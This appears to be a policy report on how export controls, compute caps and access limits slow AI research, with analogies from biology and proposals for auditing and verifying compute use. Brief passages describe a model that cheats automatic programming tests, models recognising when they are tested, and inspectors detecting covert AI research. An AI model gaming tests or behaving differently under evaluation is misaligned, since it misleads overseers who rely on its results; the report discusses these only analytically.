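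Domestic chips have contributed much less so far. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 25 times less total compute than Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, according to CFR. A large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026). Chinese companies can still use domestic chips to serve customers, which leaves more of their Nvidia chips for research.

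Chinese models are closer to the frontier than their compute implies, and none of these supplies of chips explains why. Distillation and open publication may explain it, because both let a developer skip experiments that its rivals had to run. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese developers used American open models extensively. How much each of the two practices contributed is unknown, but American companies have begun to block distillation, which provides some recent evidence on its effect.

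### Delays in late 2026

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with two Chinese developers, that Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One of these people attributed the delay partly to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new limits on overseas chips could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

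Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. Like V3, the model suggests that a developer short of compute can still find better methods, though the comparison with larger models is Z.ai's own.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. The estimate is plausible if about half of Moonshot's training chips are abroad, because losing them would double the length of a training run. Tencent also expects a delay to its Hunyuan model, according to Radar Digital.

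If the time between releases doubles, progress may slow by less than half, because each release could be a bigger step than before. The effect depends mainly on whether Moonshot's remaining compute can grow. If it can triple every year, losing half of it is a one-off setback of nearly eight months. If smuggled chips, domestic chips and licensed H200s together cannot supply that growth, the rule works more like a freeze on Moonshot's compute.

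### Studies of the effect on research

The most careful study of how export controls affect innovation in China examines an earlier rule, from 2007, in which the United States restricted exports to China of civilian goods that also had military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

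The affected firms imported 89.5% less of the controlled goods by value from the United States, and 55.4% less from the whole world. Their spending on research and development rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. The Chinese suppliers of the controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications in the restricted technologies. Liu and colleagues conclude that export controls can speed up innovation in the country they target.

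That result only partly applies to AI. Research spending and patents measure effort better than progress, and a firm that has to replace a lost import may file many patents just to get back to where it was. Some of DeepSeek's work on the H800 was this kind of recovery. The 2007 rule also covered goods that other firms in China could learn to make, whereas Huawei is still far from replacing Nvidia. Controls don't always increase patenting, either. Chinese firms that the US government put on its Entity List, a blacklist of named companies, later produced fewer and weaker patents.

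Jin and colleagues studied the AI controls by counting how often developers forked (copied for their own use) code repositories on GitHub around four policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of repositories related to language models rose by 0.143 per repository per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The researchers read this as a move towards open AI systems that Chinese developers can run and adapt themselves.

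The size of this effect is doubtful because the study inferred where developers live from the time of day. It counted every fork up to a certain hour as Chinese and every later one as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes the European working day and the morning on the American east coast. DeepSeek's release of V3, less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, would also have increased forking by itself.

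The same study found that after 2022 China gained on the United States in the number of papers about compressing models, fine-tuning and running them efficiently, and fitting them onto small devices. One would expect this if a shortage of chips had redirected research. But the study compared the number of papers rather than their share of each country's research, and Chinese AI research was growing sharply anyway. The topics that Jin and colleagues highlight also concern running and adapting models more than training them, so the finding is only indirect evidence about capability research.

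A 2026 conference abstract, *Hardware Restrictions and AI Competition*, reports that scores on AI benchmarks rose after each phase of the restrictions on Nvidia chips. Scores would have risen without the restrictions too, so the increases cannot show what effect the controls had. None of these studies has a comparison case in which China could buy as many chips as it wanted.

### Did the controls slow research?

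DeepSeek developed influential methods while the controls were in force, which shows that research on methods can continue under a loose limit on hardware. This is good evidence for the view that controls barely affect algorithmic progress, a view close to Barnett's conclusion about compute caps. But DeepSeek had thousands of chips that were nearly as good as the best available, and V3's training cluster was 256 times as large as the strict eight-chip cap that Barnett considered. DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence about a tight limit, or about a cap on every developer, which would also have reduced the number of new methods that DeepSeek could borrow from abroad.

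The opposite view, that the controls slow research substantially, may be right if the comparison is with how fast China would have advanced had it been free to buy chips. A country that is catching up can copy methods, so it should advance faster than the leader, and with more compute Chinese developers might have drawn level by now. But the controls cannot have halved China's speed relative to the United States. If Chinese capabilities had advanced at half the American speed since October 2022, China would now be about two years further behind than it was then, and it is not.

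The evidence fits a delay of some months better than it fits either view, and most of the delay probably comes from smaller training runs. DeepSeek attributed V3.2's weakness to a shortage of training operations, not of ideas. Chinese companies have also published their model weights and many of their efficiency methods, and Jin and colleagues think the controls encouraged this openness. American companies can use the same methods with far more compute, so some of the innovation that scarcity produced in China has probably sped up American research.

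## What happens when scientists lose access to tools, materials or models?

DeepSeek developed its methods under export controls but still had thousands of chips, while a typical academic AI researcher can use about four at a time, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. University researchers have, in effect, worked for years under a hardware cap half the size of the strict eight-chip limit that Barnett considered.

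Having only four chips limits some kinds of research far more than others, even on the generous assumption that all four are H100s. At 30% of peak speed, they could run every experiment in the Transformer paper in under ten hours and match GPT-2's training compute in under three weeks. Barnett projects that the median compute-using innovation of 2028 will require 10²⁴ operations, which would take the four chips 26 years.

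### What academics stopped studying

The shortage of compute seems to affect what academics study more than how much they publish. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) counted deep learning papers at ten leading AI conferences and found that companies' share had risen steadily, and faster after 2012, mainly because of the largest technology firms. Most other groups' shares stayed about level, which was possible because the count credits a paper to every group with at least one co-author. The change therefore came more from companies entering the field than from universities leaving it.

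Academics lost ground in the research that needs the most compute. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) found that academic-only teams had become rarer in this research, especially in work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. In 2024, companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI identified none from academia.

The 2024 study claims only that the decline coincided with the growing gap in compute, so compute may not be the only cause. Companies also pay more, and when a professor joins one to work on large models, that research moves out of academia. The study adds that academic groups may lack engineers who specialise in the hardware, a problem that extra chips would not solve.

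Evidence on whether more compute makes research more influential is mixed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that compute correlates with both citations and national funding, so strong teams may attract all three. It found no strong link between compute and whether researchers worked in a university or a company, possibly because the companies with the most chips publish only part of their work. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examines papers from leading conferences on language processing and reaches the more cautious conclusion stated in its title.

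Public programmes offer some relief. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, which gives American researchers computing time, supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. That figure does not measure the effect on their research, and nobody seems to have compared their work with that of applicants the programme turned down. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* asks whether such programmes will reach institutions with few resources, and whether researchers there know how to use them.

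Universities' shortage of compute probably slows frontier AI research only a little, because companies can run the large experiments that universities cannot. Academics have often used small machines to develop ideas that later worked at scale. Outside scrutiny may suffer more, since a university team that cannot train or run a large model has trouble checking a company's claims about one.

### Closed models and secret methods

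Researchers can lose access to models as well as chips. Nobody seems to have measured how much it hindered outside researchers when Anthropic kept Mythos unreleased in April 2026, or when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that summer.

Cotra estimates that AI made Anthropic's work on methods two to three times as fast. An outside team that benefited as much and then lost all AI help would fall to between a third and a half of its previous speed, which gives a rough upper limit on the loss. A team that loses only the newest model should slow down much less, because it can use an older model or a competitor's. Researchers who study a particular model's behaviour can't switch to another model in this way.

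Grants can help researchers pay for computing and commercial models, but they don't provide access to a model that its developer withholds. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes cloud computing as prohibitively expensive for leading-edge academic research. It welcomes partnerships in which the US National Science Foundation and Department of Energy let researchers use their grants to pay for commercial models.

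Secrecy about methods mostly slows people who lack the resources to rediscover them. In the NanoGPT speedrun, borrowed and adapted ideas produced a 20-fold speed-up. The contestants would have had to find those ideas themselves if nobody outside had published anything. Secrecy may also hurt the leading company, because outsiders cannot improve on an idea they have never seen. The best measurement of this second effect comes from research involving laboratory mice.

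### Mice that became easier to get

In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice for research. The Cre-lox method lets scientists switch a gene on or off in one kind of tissue, and Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. DuPont required even academics to buy costly licences and give it a share of the income from later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, it signed agreements with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, that removed most of these conditions. Academics then only had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016).

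*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used these agreements as a natural experiment. It counted later citations to 2,171 papers that each introduced a new kind of mouse. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite the paper that introduced it, so the citations roughly track the research done with it. Of these papers, 130 described Cre-lox or Onco mice. The others described mice made by different methods or with natural mutations, and access to those did not change. The study compared how citations to the two groups changed after the agreements. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all mouse research equally.

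Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, gives these results for the mice that became easier to get:

| Citations | Change relative to other mice |
|---|---|
| All | +30% |
| In the first three years | +22% |
| In years four to six | +43% |
| By senior authors who had not cited the mouse before | +38% |
| By senior authors who had cited it before | +14% (not significant) |
| With keywords new to the mouse | +26% |
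| With old keywords | −8% (not significant) |

Most of the extra research came from newcomers and went in new directions. The effect was larger for Cre-lox mice (47%), which had been very hard to obtain, than for Onco mice (27%), which scientists had already shared informally. The 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics* reports that the extra work on Cre-lox mice appeared in basic research journals and the extra work on Onco mice in applied ones. Before the agreements, scientists could study Onco mice but risked a dispute with DuPont if their work moved towards a product.

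Some of the 30% increase may have come from scientists who switched from one mouse to another, which would not add to research as a whole. Closing access might also have a different effect from opening it. An exact reversal would cut later research by 23%, but if laboratories that already had the mice carried on, the loss would fall almost entirely on newcomers.

### Stem cells and the missing federal money

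In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The government would pay for work on existing cell lines (populations of cells kept growing in the laboratory), but not for work on new ones. The limits did not apply to private or state money. A laboratory that used both federal and other money had to keep the work funded by each physically separate.

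Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect through citations to 16 core papers from before the policy. They compared the gap between American and foreign citations to these papers with the same gap for 51 core papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. Both fields began with breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, but the policy affected only stem cell research. The comparison should therefore remove the effect of the general decline in America's share of world science.

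American stem cell research fell 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. By 2007, the gap was no longer statistically significant. If expected output had been the same every year, these shortfalls would add up to nearly three years' worth of research lost over seven years.

Universities with other sources of money recovered best. Output fell by an average of 33% at the top 25 American universities and 46% at other American institutions. The top universities recovered almost fully after 2003, while the others recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State money came too late to explain the start of the recovery, since the first state to pay out research grants, New Jersey, did so only in December 2005.

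Papers that American scientists wrote with foreign partners also fell much less than papers with only American authors. The joint papers declined in 2001 but not afterwards. Several other countries, including Britain and Israel, were increasing their commitment to the field at the time.

These estimates have three weaknesses. They are relative, so faster growth abroad would look the same as a decline at home. The drop in 2001 came too early for the August policy to explain most of it, because a project takes six months to a year to reach publication. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put grant applications on hold. Finally, when they used other stem cell research as the comparison group, only the drop in 2002–2003 remained significant. They think this group is a poor control because scientists could easily move into it from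 embryonic stem cells. But any such movement also means the policy stopped less research than the main figures suggest.

The worldwide effect was smaller than the American one. Before 2001, American and foreign scientists cited the core papers about equally often, so a 59% fall in American output would have cut the world total by about 30% if foreign work had continued unchanged.

### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

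After the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001, Congress restricted possession of "select agents", a list of pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax and the Ebola virus. Laboratories had to register, guard their samples and track transfers, and their staff had to pass security checks. The law barred some people, including those with serious criminal convictions and most nationals of certain countries. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports that more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval by the end of 2012.

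In 2010, Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined the effect by calculating the number of research papers per million dollars of US funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover. The first two columns of figures below come from their study, as Morse reports it.

| Pathogen | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise beyond the control's |
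|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | |

The researchers' estimate of a two- to fivefold rise in cost seems to leave out the rise for the control. CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) notes that they also could not match funding to particular papers.

Some of the remaining rise probably has nothing to do with the rules. Funding for this research surged after 2001, and extra money usually brings diminishing returns. If output rises with the square root of funding, a tenfold increase in funding makes each paper 3.2 times as expensive, even without new rules. Morse adds that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the rising price of animals or the cost of animal studies in high-security laboratories. He co-chaired the committee that designed the first version of the rules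 in 1996, so he has an interest in the question, but these objections are reasonable.

Interviews suggest that the rules caused delays. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, quotes an army virologist who needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter even the laboratory one level below, where they train. Some scientists said the paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money went to guards, cameras and walls.

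The number of papers on these pathogens still rose markedly, because funding grew faster than the cost of each result. The work also spread to more institutions. New scientists entered the field, but many soon left. Morse suggests that some were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up the work. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola.

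### A pause that nobody measured

The US government's pause on "gain-of-function" research looks more like a pause in AI development, but it is much less informative for a regulator. Under the terms described in HHS's *Deliberative Process and Funding Pause on Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research*, from October 2014 agencies stopped releasing federal money for experiments that would make certain viruses, such as influenza, more harmful or more transmissible between mammals. The pause ended in 2017, when officials replaced it with case-by-case review.

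No study seems to have measured how much the pause slowed research, and doing so would be difficult. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identified about 7,000 papers on gain- and loss-of-function research from 2000 to mid-2022. It found that scientists use the same procedures to strengthen pathogens and to weaken them. A count of such papers would therefore include a lot of work that the pause never covered.

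The pause may also have stopped too little research to have a noticeable effect. Critics complain that NIH kept funding work on SARS-like coronaviruses in Wuhan throughout, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025). After 2017, the new review panel examined only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The pause did affect at least one scientist, a bird flu researcher who told his wife that it might be time to leave academic research, the NZ Herald reports. He stayed and opened his own laboratory in 2017.

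A stricter American policy may be easier to study. It ends federal support for any research the government classifies as gain-of-function. According to Infection Control Today (2026), the policy takes effect in mid-November 2026.

### How far the biology applies to AI

Stem cell scientists escaped a funding limit by finding other money, which took the richest institutions about three years. The leading AI companies already run on private money, so conditions on public grants would barely affect them. A company could not escape a legal cap on compute by finding another investor. It would have to move the work abroad or use chips that the regulator doesn't know about. Moving could be much quicker for AI than for stem cells, because a company can rent an existing data centre abroad. The November export rule is meant to stop Chinese developers from doing this.

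In the earlier example without any limit, AI methods improve 27-fold in three years. A temporary loss of access on the scale of the stem cell case could therefore matter much more for AI, if a regulator could impose one on such wealthy companies.

The biology cases suggest that restricted access hurts newcomers and poorer institutions most. In a field with hundreds of laboratories, that means fewer people trying fewer ideas. But a handful of companies do most frontier AI research, so a rule that denies outsiders the best models or chips may hardly change how fast the frontier advances, while making those companies more dominant. It could still reduce the variety of ideas that the companies later pick up, as DuPont's licences seem to have reduced the variety of ideas in mouse research.

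Rules that only make research more expensive would probably slow a fast-growing company temporarily. If a security rule raised the cost of every AI experiment 3.7-fold, the larger of the two increases for pathogens, a company whose spending quadruples every year would return to its old number of experiments in just over 11 months. Like a one-off cut in compute, the rule would leave the company just over 11 months behind its original path.

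Losing access to a strong AI model differs from these cases because a researcher loses a tool and some of her workforce together, while a biologist who loses a mouse or a cell line still has her colleagues. Restricted access to models should therefore hurt more as AI does more of the research, especially for teams with few human staff to fall back on. On the other hand, AI agents could take over much of the paperwork that slowed pathogen research, though they could not shorten a wait of six to nine months for clearance.

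## How could a regulator tell whether research has slowed?

Furman and colleagues could estimate how much funding limits damaged American stem cell research because foreign scientists weren't subject to them. A rule that covered every leading AI company would leave no such comparison group, so a regulator would have to compare progress under the rule with a forecast of progress without it. A forecast based on the earlier trend would have been badly wrong in 2026, because AI time horizons began doubling about twice as fast. If a rule had halved the new pace, the horizon would have stayed close to its old trend, and the regulator would have concluded that the rule did nothing.

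The full delay in capability from a one-off cut also takes years to build up, so a regulator who wants to know sooner has to look at the research itself as well as the models it produces.

### What the models can do

Measuring a rate of progress requires a scale with equal steps, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has none. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is always the same difference in temperature, ten more points on a benchmark may be a small improvement or a large one. Time horizons have the same problem, since Fithian found that some tenfold increases were much easier than others. Research at a constant speed could therefore seem to slow down just because models had reached a harder part of the scale.

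Measuring delays in months avoids some of this trouble. When Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months, it only had to know when each side reached the same score, not how much capability each point represented. But this method requires a comparison with a developer that isn't subject to the rule, ideally one that doesn't learn from developers that are.

The tests are also running out of difficult tasks. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Cotra had written in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted METR's benchmark, which was partly why the confidence interval for its time horizon was so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress. Data from many models give a more precise trend, but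 the regulator would care most about the newest models, where the uncertainty is greatest.

Harder tests are expensive to make. If the time horizon grows tenfold a year, a test built around one-week tasks needs ten-week tasks a year later, and people have to do those tasks to measure how long they take.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers need this kind of judgement to choose a research direction, and they may not learn for months whether they chose well. An index made up mostly of programming and mathematics, where Epoch AI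 found acceleration, could keep rising while models' research judgement hardly improved.

Pretraining loss has no such shortage of tasks, because any new text can serve as a test. Kaplan acknowledges that loss is useful for forecasting, which also makes it a useful early signal. Larsen and colleagues add that because loss is a concrete number, a company would find it harder to manipulate than a requirement to write a convincing safety case (an argument that a model is safe). But loss can fail completely as a measure of research speed. A regulator who watched only OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have reported almost no progress for nearly three years, while the models improved rapidly.

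Mowshowitz reports that METR had staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and could still only narrow the recent speed-up in capabilities to a factor of between about 1.3 and 3. If a regulator halved the speed of progress and measured the change with the same precision, it could say only that the speed had fallen by between a quarter and two thirds.

### What the researchers do

Surveys of staff are quick and cheap, but the answers vary widely, as with the fourfold and twelvefold gains that Anthropic's employees reported. Timing their work is more objective but has become harder. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that many developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates measures based on time per task. Suppose a developer used to finish one task in two hours and now runs four in parallel, finishing them all in three hours. Each task takes 50% longer,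 but she completes 2.7 times as many per hour. METR is considering automated analysis of the agents' transcripts as an alternative.

A count of human researchers leaves out AI agents. OpenAI also counts agent-workdays, but the amount of useful work in an agent-workday changes as agents improve. Agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, so the same number of agent-workdays would have supplied more useful research labour in October than in March.

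A regulator needs to know the size of a company's experiments as well as the number. Prime Intellect's agents made their 10,000 runs on a small model. A company that halved the size of its experiments could run twice as many and learn less about which methods work at scale. A regulator could ask how many experiments a company runs in each size range, with size measured as a fraction of the company's largest training run. If Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier version is right, the number in the top range matters most, because extra labour cannot replace those experiments.

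Compute is easier to count than any of these. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the few aspects of AI development that inspectors could verify now or soon. Inspection is also easier because only a small number of companies have enough compute to matter. But even a perfect figure for research compute would measure only one input, and how much a cut slows research also depends on how easily labour can replace compute.

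### A public account of compute

Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme, designed to support their share cap, is the most detailed plan for measuring compute by use. A company would first log every job on its chips, in chip-hours. For a research job, the log would record who owns it, which chips it used and when, its code and data, and any other jobs or agents it started. An auditor could then connect an AI agent's own compute with the experiments it launched. For customer use, the log would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the conversation was later used for training. The company would also keep a transcript, unless it had promised the customer not to retain data.

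Next, the company would convert hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents. This can change research's measured share. Suppose a company uses 400 hours on new chips for research and 600 hours on H100s for customers. Research takes 40% of the hours, but if a new chip does 2.5 times the work of an H100, research takes 62.5% of the compute. The right ratio also depends on the job. An H800 has slower links, so it does less work than an H100 when a company trains one model across many chips. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their conversion ratios.

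AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and the company would estimate how much compute was idle because of spare chips, downtime or new racks not yet in service. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the 66% that goes to capability research is made up of 64% for research jobs and 2% for customer conversations that later feed into training. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start by auditing the jobs that use the most compute.

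The company would publish the resulting breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects it had classified as non-capability work, chosen in proportion to their compute. If 5% of the compute in that category actually went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time, though readers would still have to recognise it from the description.

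Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They would then move the disclosures to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reports. They expect that this would make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully to avoid making false statements.

Finally, an outside auditor would check the disclosure. Lifland divides this into confirming that the compute the auditor can see was used as the company says, and confirming that the company has no other compute. He thinks nearly every limit on AI research, short of switching off the chips, requires both checks. For example, a rule that requires approval before a training run is hard to enforce if the company has compute the auditor can't see. He considers publishing the figures desirable but less essential than verifying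 them.

### How much an error of 6% matters

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would face strong pressure to report favourable numbers. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under that pressure. Nobody has yet tried these measures together with the basic procedure, so the 6% figure is not an estimate of how accurate the first disclosures would be.

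If the 6% is relative to the reported share, it has little effect. A company that reports 15% would be using at most 15.9%, which would shorten the delay from the cap by less than three weeks. If the 6% means six percentage points of the company's total compute, the effect is much larger. The table uses the earlier delay formula and assumes that capability research started at 66% of total compute and that total compute triples every year.

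| Reported share | Delay if the report is accurate | Delay if the true share is six points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0 months | 10.2 months |
| 15% | 16.2 months | 12.5 months |
| 5% | 28.2 months | 19.6 months |

Even with the larger error, an auditor could tell whether a company had made the main cut, because the fall from 66% to 15% is more than eight times the size of that error. But a strict cap needs a more accurate audit than a mild one, because a few points of unreported research can more than double the research a company does under a 5% cap.

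Some errors would be deliberate. Dean and Larsen mention that executives might deceive the auditor or staff might deceive the executives. They also expect that once a company has a target to meet, its staff may gradually come to classify doubtful work in whatever way helps to meet it, even if nobody lies. An auditor who checks only the arithmetic would miss this, so the definition of capability research has to leave little room for interpretation.

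### An experiment with two purposes

Suppose a model has learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the automatic tests without solving the problem. A safety team spends 1,500 H100-hours creating tasks on which cheating fails, 8,000 training the model on them and 500 checking whether the finished model still cheats. This work makes the model more honest, and probably also better at programming, because it now has to solve the problems.

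The first 9,500 hours count as capability research under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, whatever the team intended. The last 500 are harder to classify. Dean and Larsen treat testing as safety work if it does not contribute significantly to capabilities, but the team may use the results to improve the next round of training. A job with a small effect on capabilities also fits both of Dean and Larsen's definitions, because "any" effect makes it capability research and "minimal" effects put it in the other category.

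Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer two principles that would settle most of the case. The first is that wrongly counting harmless work as capability research is better than missing real capability research. The second is that activities that take little compute can be ignored. The training hours clearly count under the first principle, and the 500 hours of testing can be ignored under the second.

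Westover and Sheffield apply three tests to a definition of capability research: whether restricting the activities it covers would substantially slow AI progress, whether it would still do so if companies reframed their work, and whether reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would pass all three tests. They want a narrower definition so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety, and because public access to models spreads power and knowledge about what the models can do. If the narrower definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider dropping the exemptions for certain safety and product work.

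However, if doubtful work counts as capability research, the anti-cheating experiment would compete for compute under a 15% cap with experiments that have no safety benefit, and the company might cancel it. A regulator could instead count only part of such work. Counting one fifth, the ratio Lifland and colleagues assumed for safety compute, would add 2,000 hours to the company's capability total instead of 9,500 or more. That might be fairer on average, but experts would probably find it harder to agree on what fraction of each experiment to count than on whether to count it.

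### Detecting forbidden research

Disclosure works for companies that a regulator already knows. A ban on some kinds of research would also require finding people who break it in secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with such a ban under an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The paper does not specify which research the ban would cover, but it lists 28 verification mechanisms in four groups.

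| Group | Mechanisms | Example | Precedent for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers over $2 billion since 2010 |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Full-time auditors on site | Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978 |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | None close |
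| Non-proliferation | 3 | Stopping the spread of models that can do AI research | Export controls on intrusion software since 2013 |

Scher does not count all of these mechanisms as verification in the strict sense, because some, such as the non-proliferation measures, prevent violations instead of detecting them. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be best at finding covert projects, and automated review of code and AI use to work best at known companies. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes quickly, but methods for checking what chips are doing still need a lot of technical development. He also warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms for surveillance or political repression.

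Small experiments are hard to detect because they need little equipment. Barnett's strict hardware cap is eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Large training runs are easier to detect. Eight H100s running at 30% of peak speed would take more than 12,000 years to perform the operations used to train GPT-6 Astra. Only very large data centres can do such work in a reasonable time, and inspectors would very probably know about them under an agreement like the one Scher considers.

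Inspectors get a second chance to catch forbidden research because researchers eventually need large runs to confirm and exploit their best methods. Inspectors could review the code of every such run for methods that nobody had published or declared. This would not stop the original discovery, but it could prevent a company from using it in a frontier model.

Automating AI research would weaken several of Scher's mechanisms. He estimates that at most tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier today, and inspectors can interview them or offer them rewards for reporting violations. AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than people. Once they can do the work alone, a covert project needs only compute. But governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than people without raising the same legal and ethical objections.

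Scher expects a legal ban to cut the total effort on frontier AI research to roughly 1–10% of its former level, even though inspectors could not find every small experiment. Most people and companies obey the law, and investors would avoid a forbidden field. He calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. If λ is 0.79, as in the earlier examples, and the remaining researchers are as productive as today's average, methods would at first improve at 3–16% of their old speed.

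No log would record that remaining effort, so inspectors might detect it only through its results. One of Scher's mechanisms is to test models for gains in capability that the declared compute and research cannot explain. Such a gain would justify an investigation but would not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict precisely how much capability a given amount of compute and research should produce. Test scores are also becoming less reliable because models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.

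## How should a regulator choose and set a limit?

Nobody can yet measure the speed of AI research precisely, so a regulator needs a limit that still works if some of the estimates behind it are wrong. Choosing one means deciding which input to restrict, what companies could use in its place, whether to aim for a one-time delay or slower growth, how strict to be, and when to revise or lift the limit. SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, specifies some of these choices but not others.

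### The scarce input and its substitutes

A limit slows research only if it restricts something researchers are short of, and the most visible input may not be the scarcest. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of a pretraining run pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks the true delay is slightly longer than this estimate.

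OpenAI calls compute a gating factor, while METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues propose surveys of research managers, which could help a regulator find out which input is scarcer. The answer will probably change as AI does more of the work.

How easily a company can replace lost compute with labour, or lost labour with compute, depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. The table applies the constant-elasticity formula, with equal weights, to two rules. The first halves the compute for experiments but does not restrict the chips that run AI agents, and the second imposes a 90-day waiting period. In the last two columns, AI has multiplied research labour tenfold and that labour doubles every six months, so the waiting period reduces it by 29%.

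| Elasticity | Compute halved, people only | Compute halved, ten times the labour | 90-day wait, ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −33% | −48% | −4% |
| 1 | −29% | −29% | −16% |
| 2.58 | −27% | −11% | −24% |

While people do the research, a waiting period has no effect, and a compute limit works about equally well at any of these elasticities. Once AI supplies most of the labour, the better rule depends on how easily labour can replace compute. If the two are complements, the regulator should restrict compute, because a short wait hardly slows research. If they are strong substitutes, the same wait reduces research effort more than twice as much as halving the compute for experiments.

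Since estimates of the elasticity range from about zero to 2.6, the regulator would like a rule whose effect doesn't depend on it. A cap that also covers the chips running AI agents nearly achieves this. If AI does all the research, halving the compute for both experiments and agents halves research effort at every elasticity. Better methods will later let the same chips supply more AI labour, and a waiting period is most useful against that. This is a good reason to combine a broad compute cap with a waiting period, even if one of them turns out to add little.

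### A single delay or slower growth

A share cap causes roughly one fixed delay, so a regulator can work backwards from the delay to the percentage. If research starts at a share s₀ of total compute, and total compute grows at a continuous rate g, the share that eventually causes a delay of D years is

s = s₀ · e^(−gD)

With a starting share of 66%, this gives:

| Delay wanted | Cap if compute triples yearly | Cap if compute quadruples yearly |
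|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 38% | 33% |
| 12 months | 22% | 17% |
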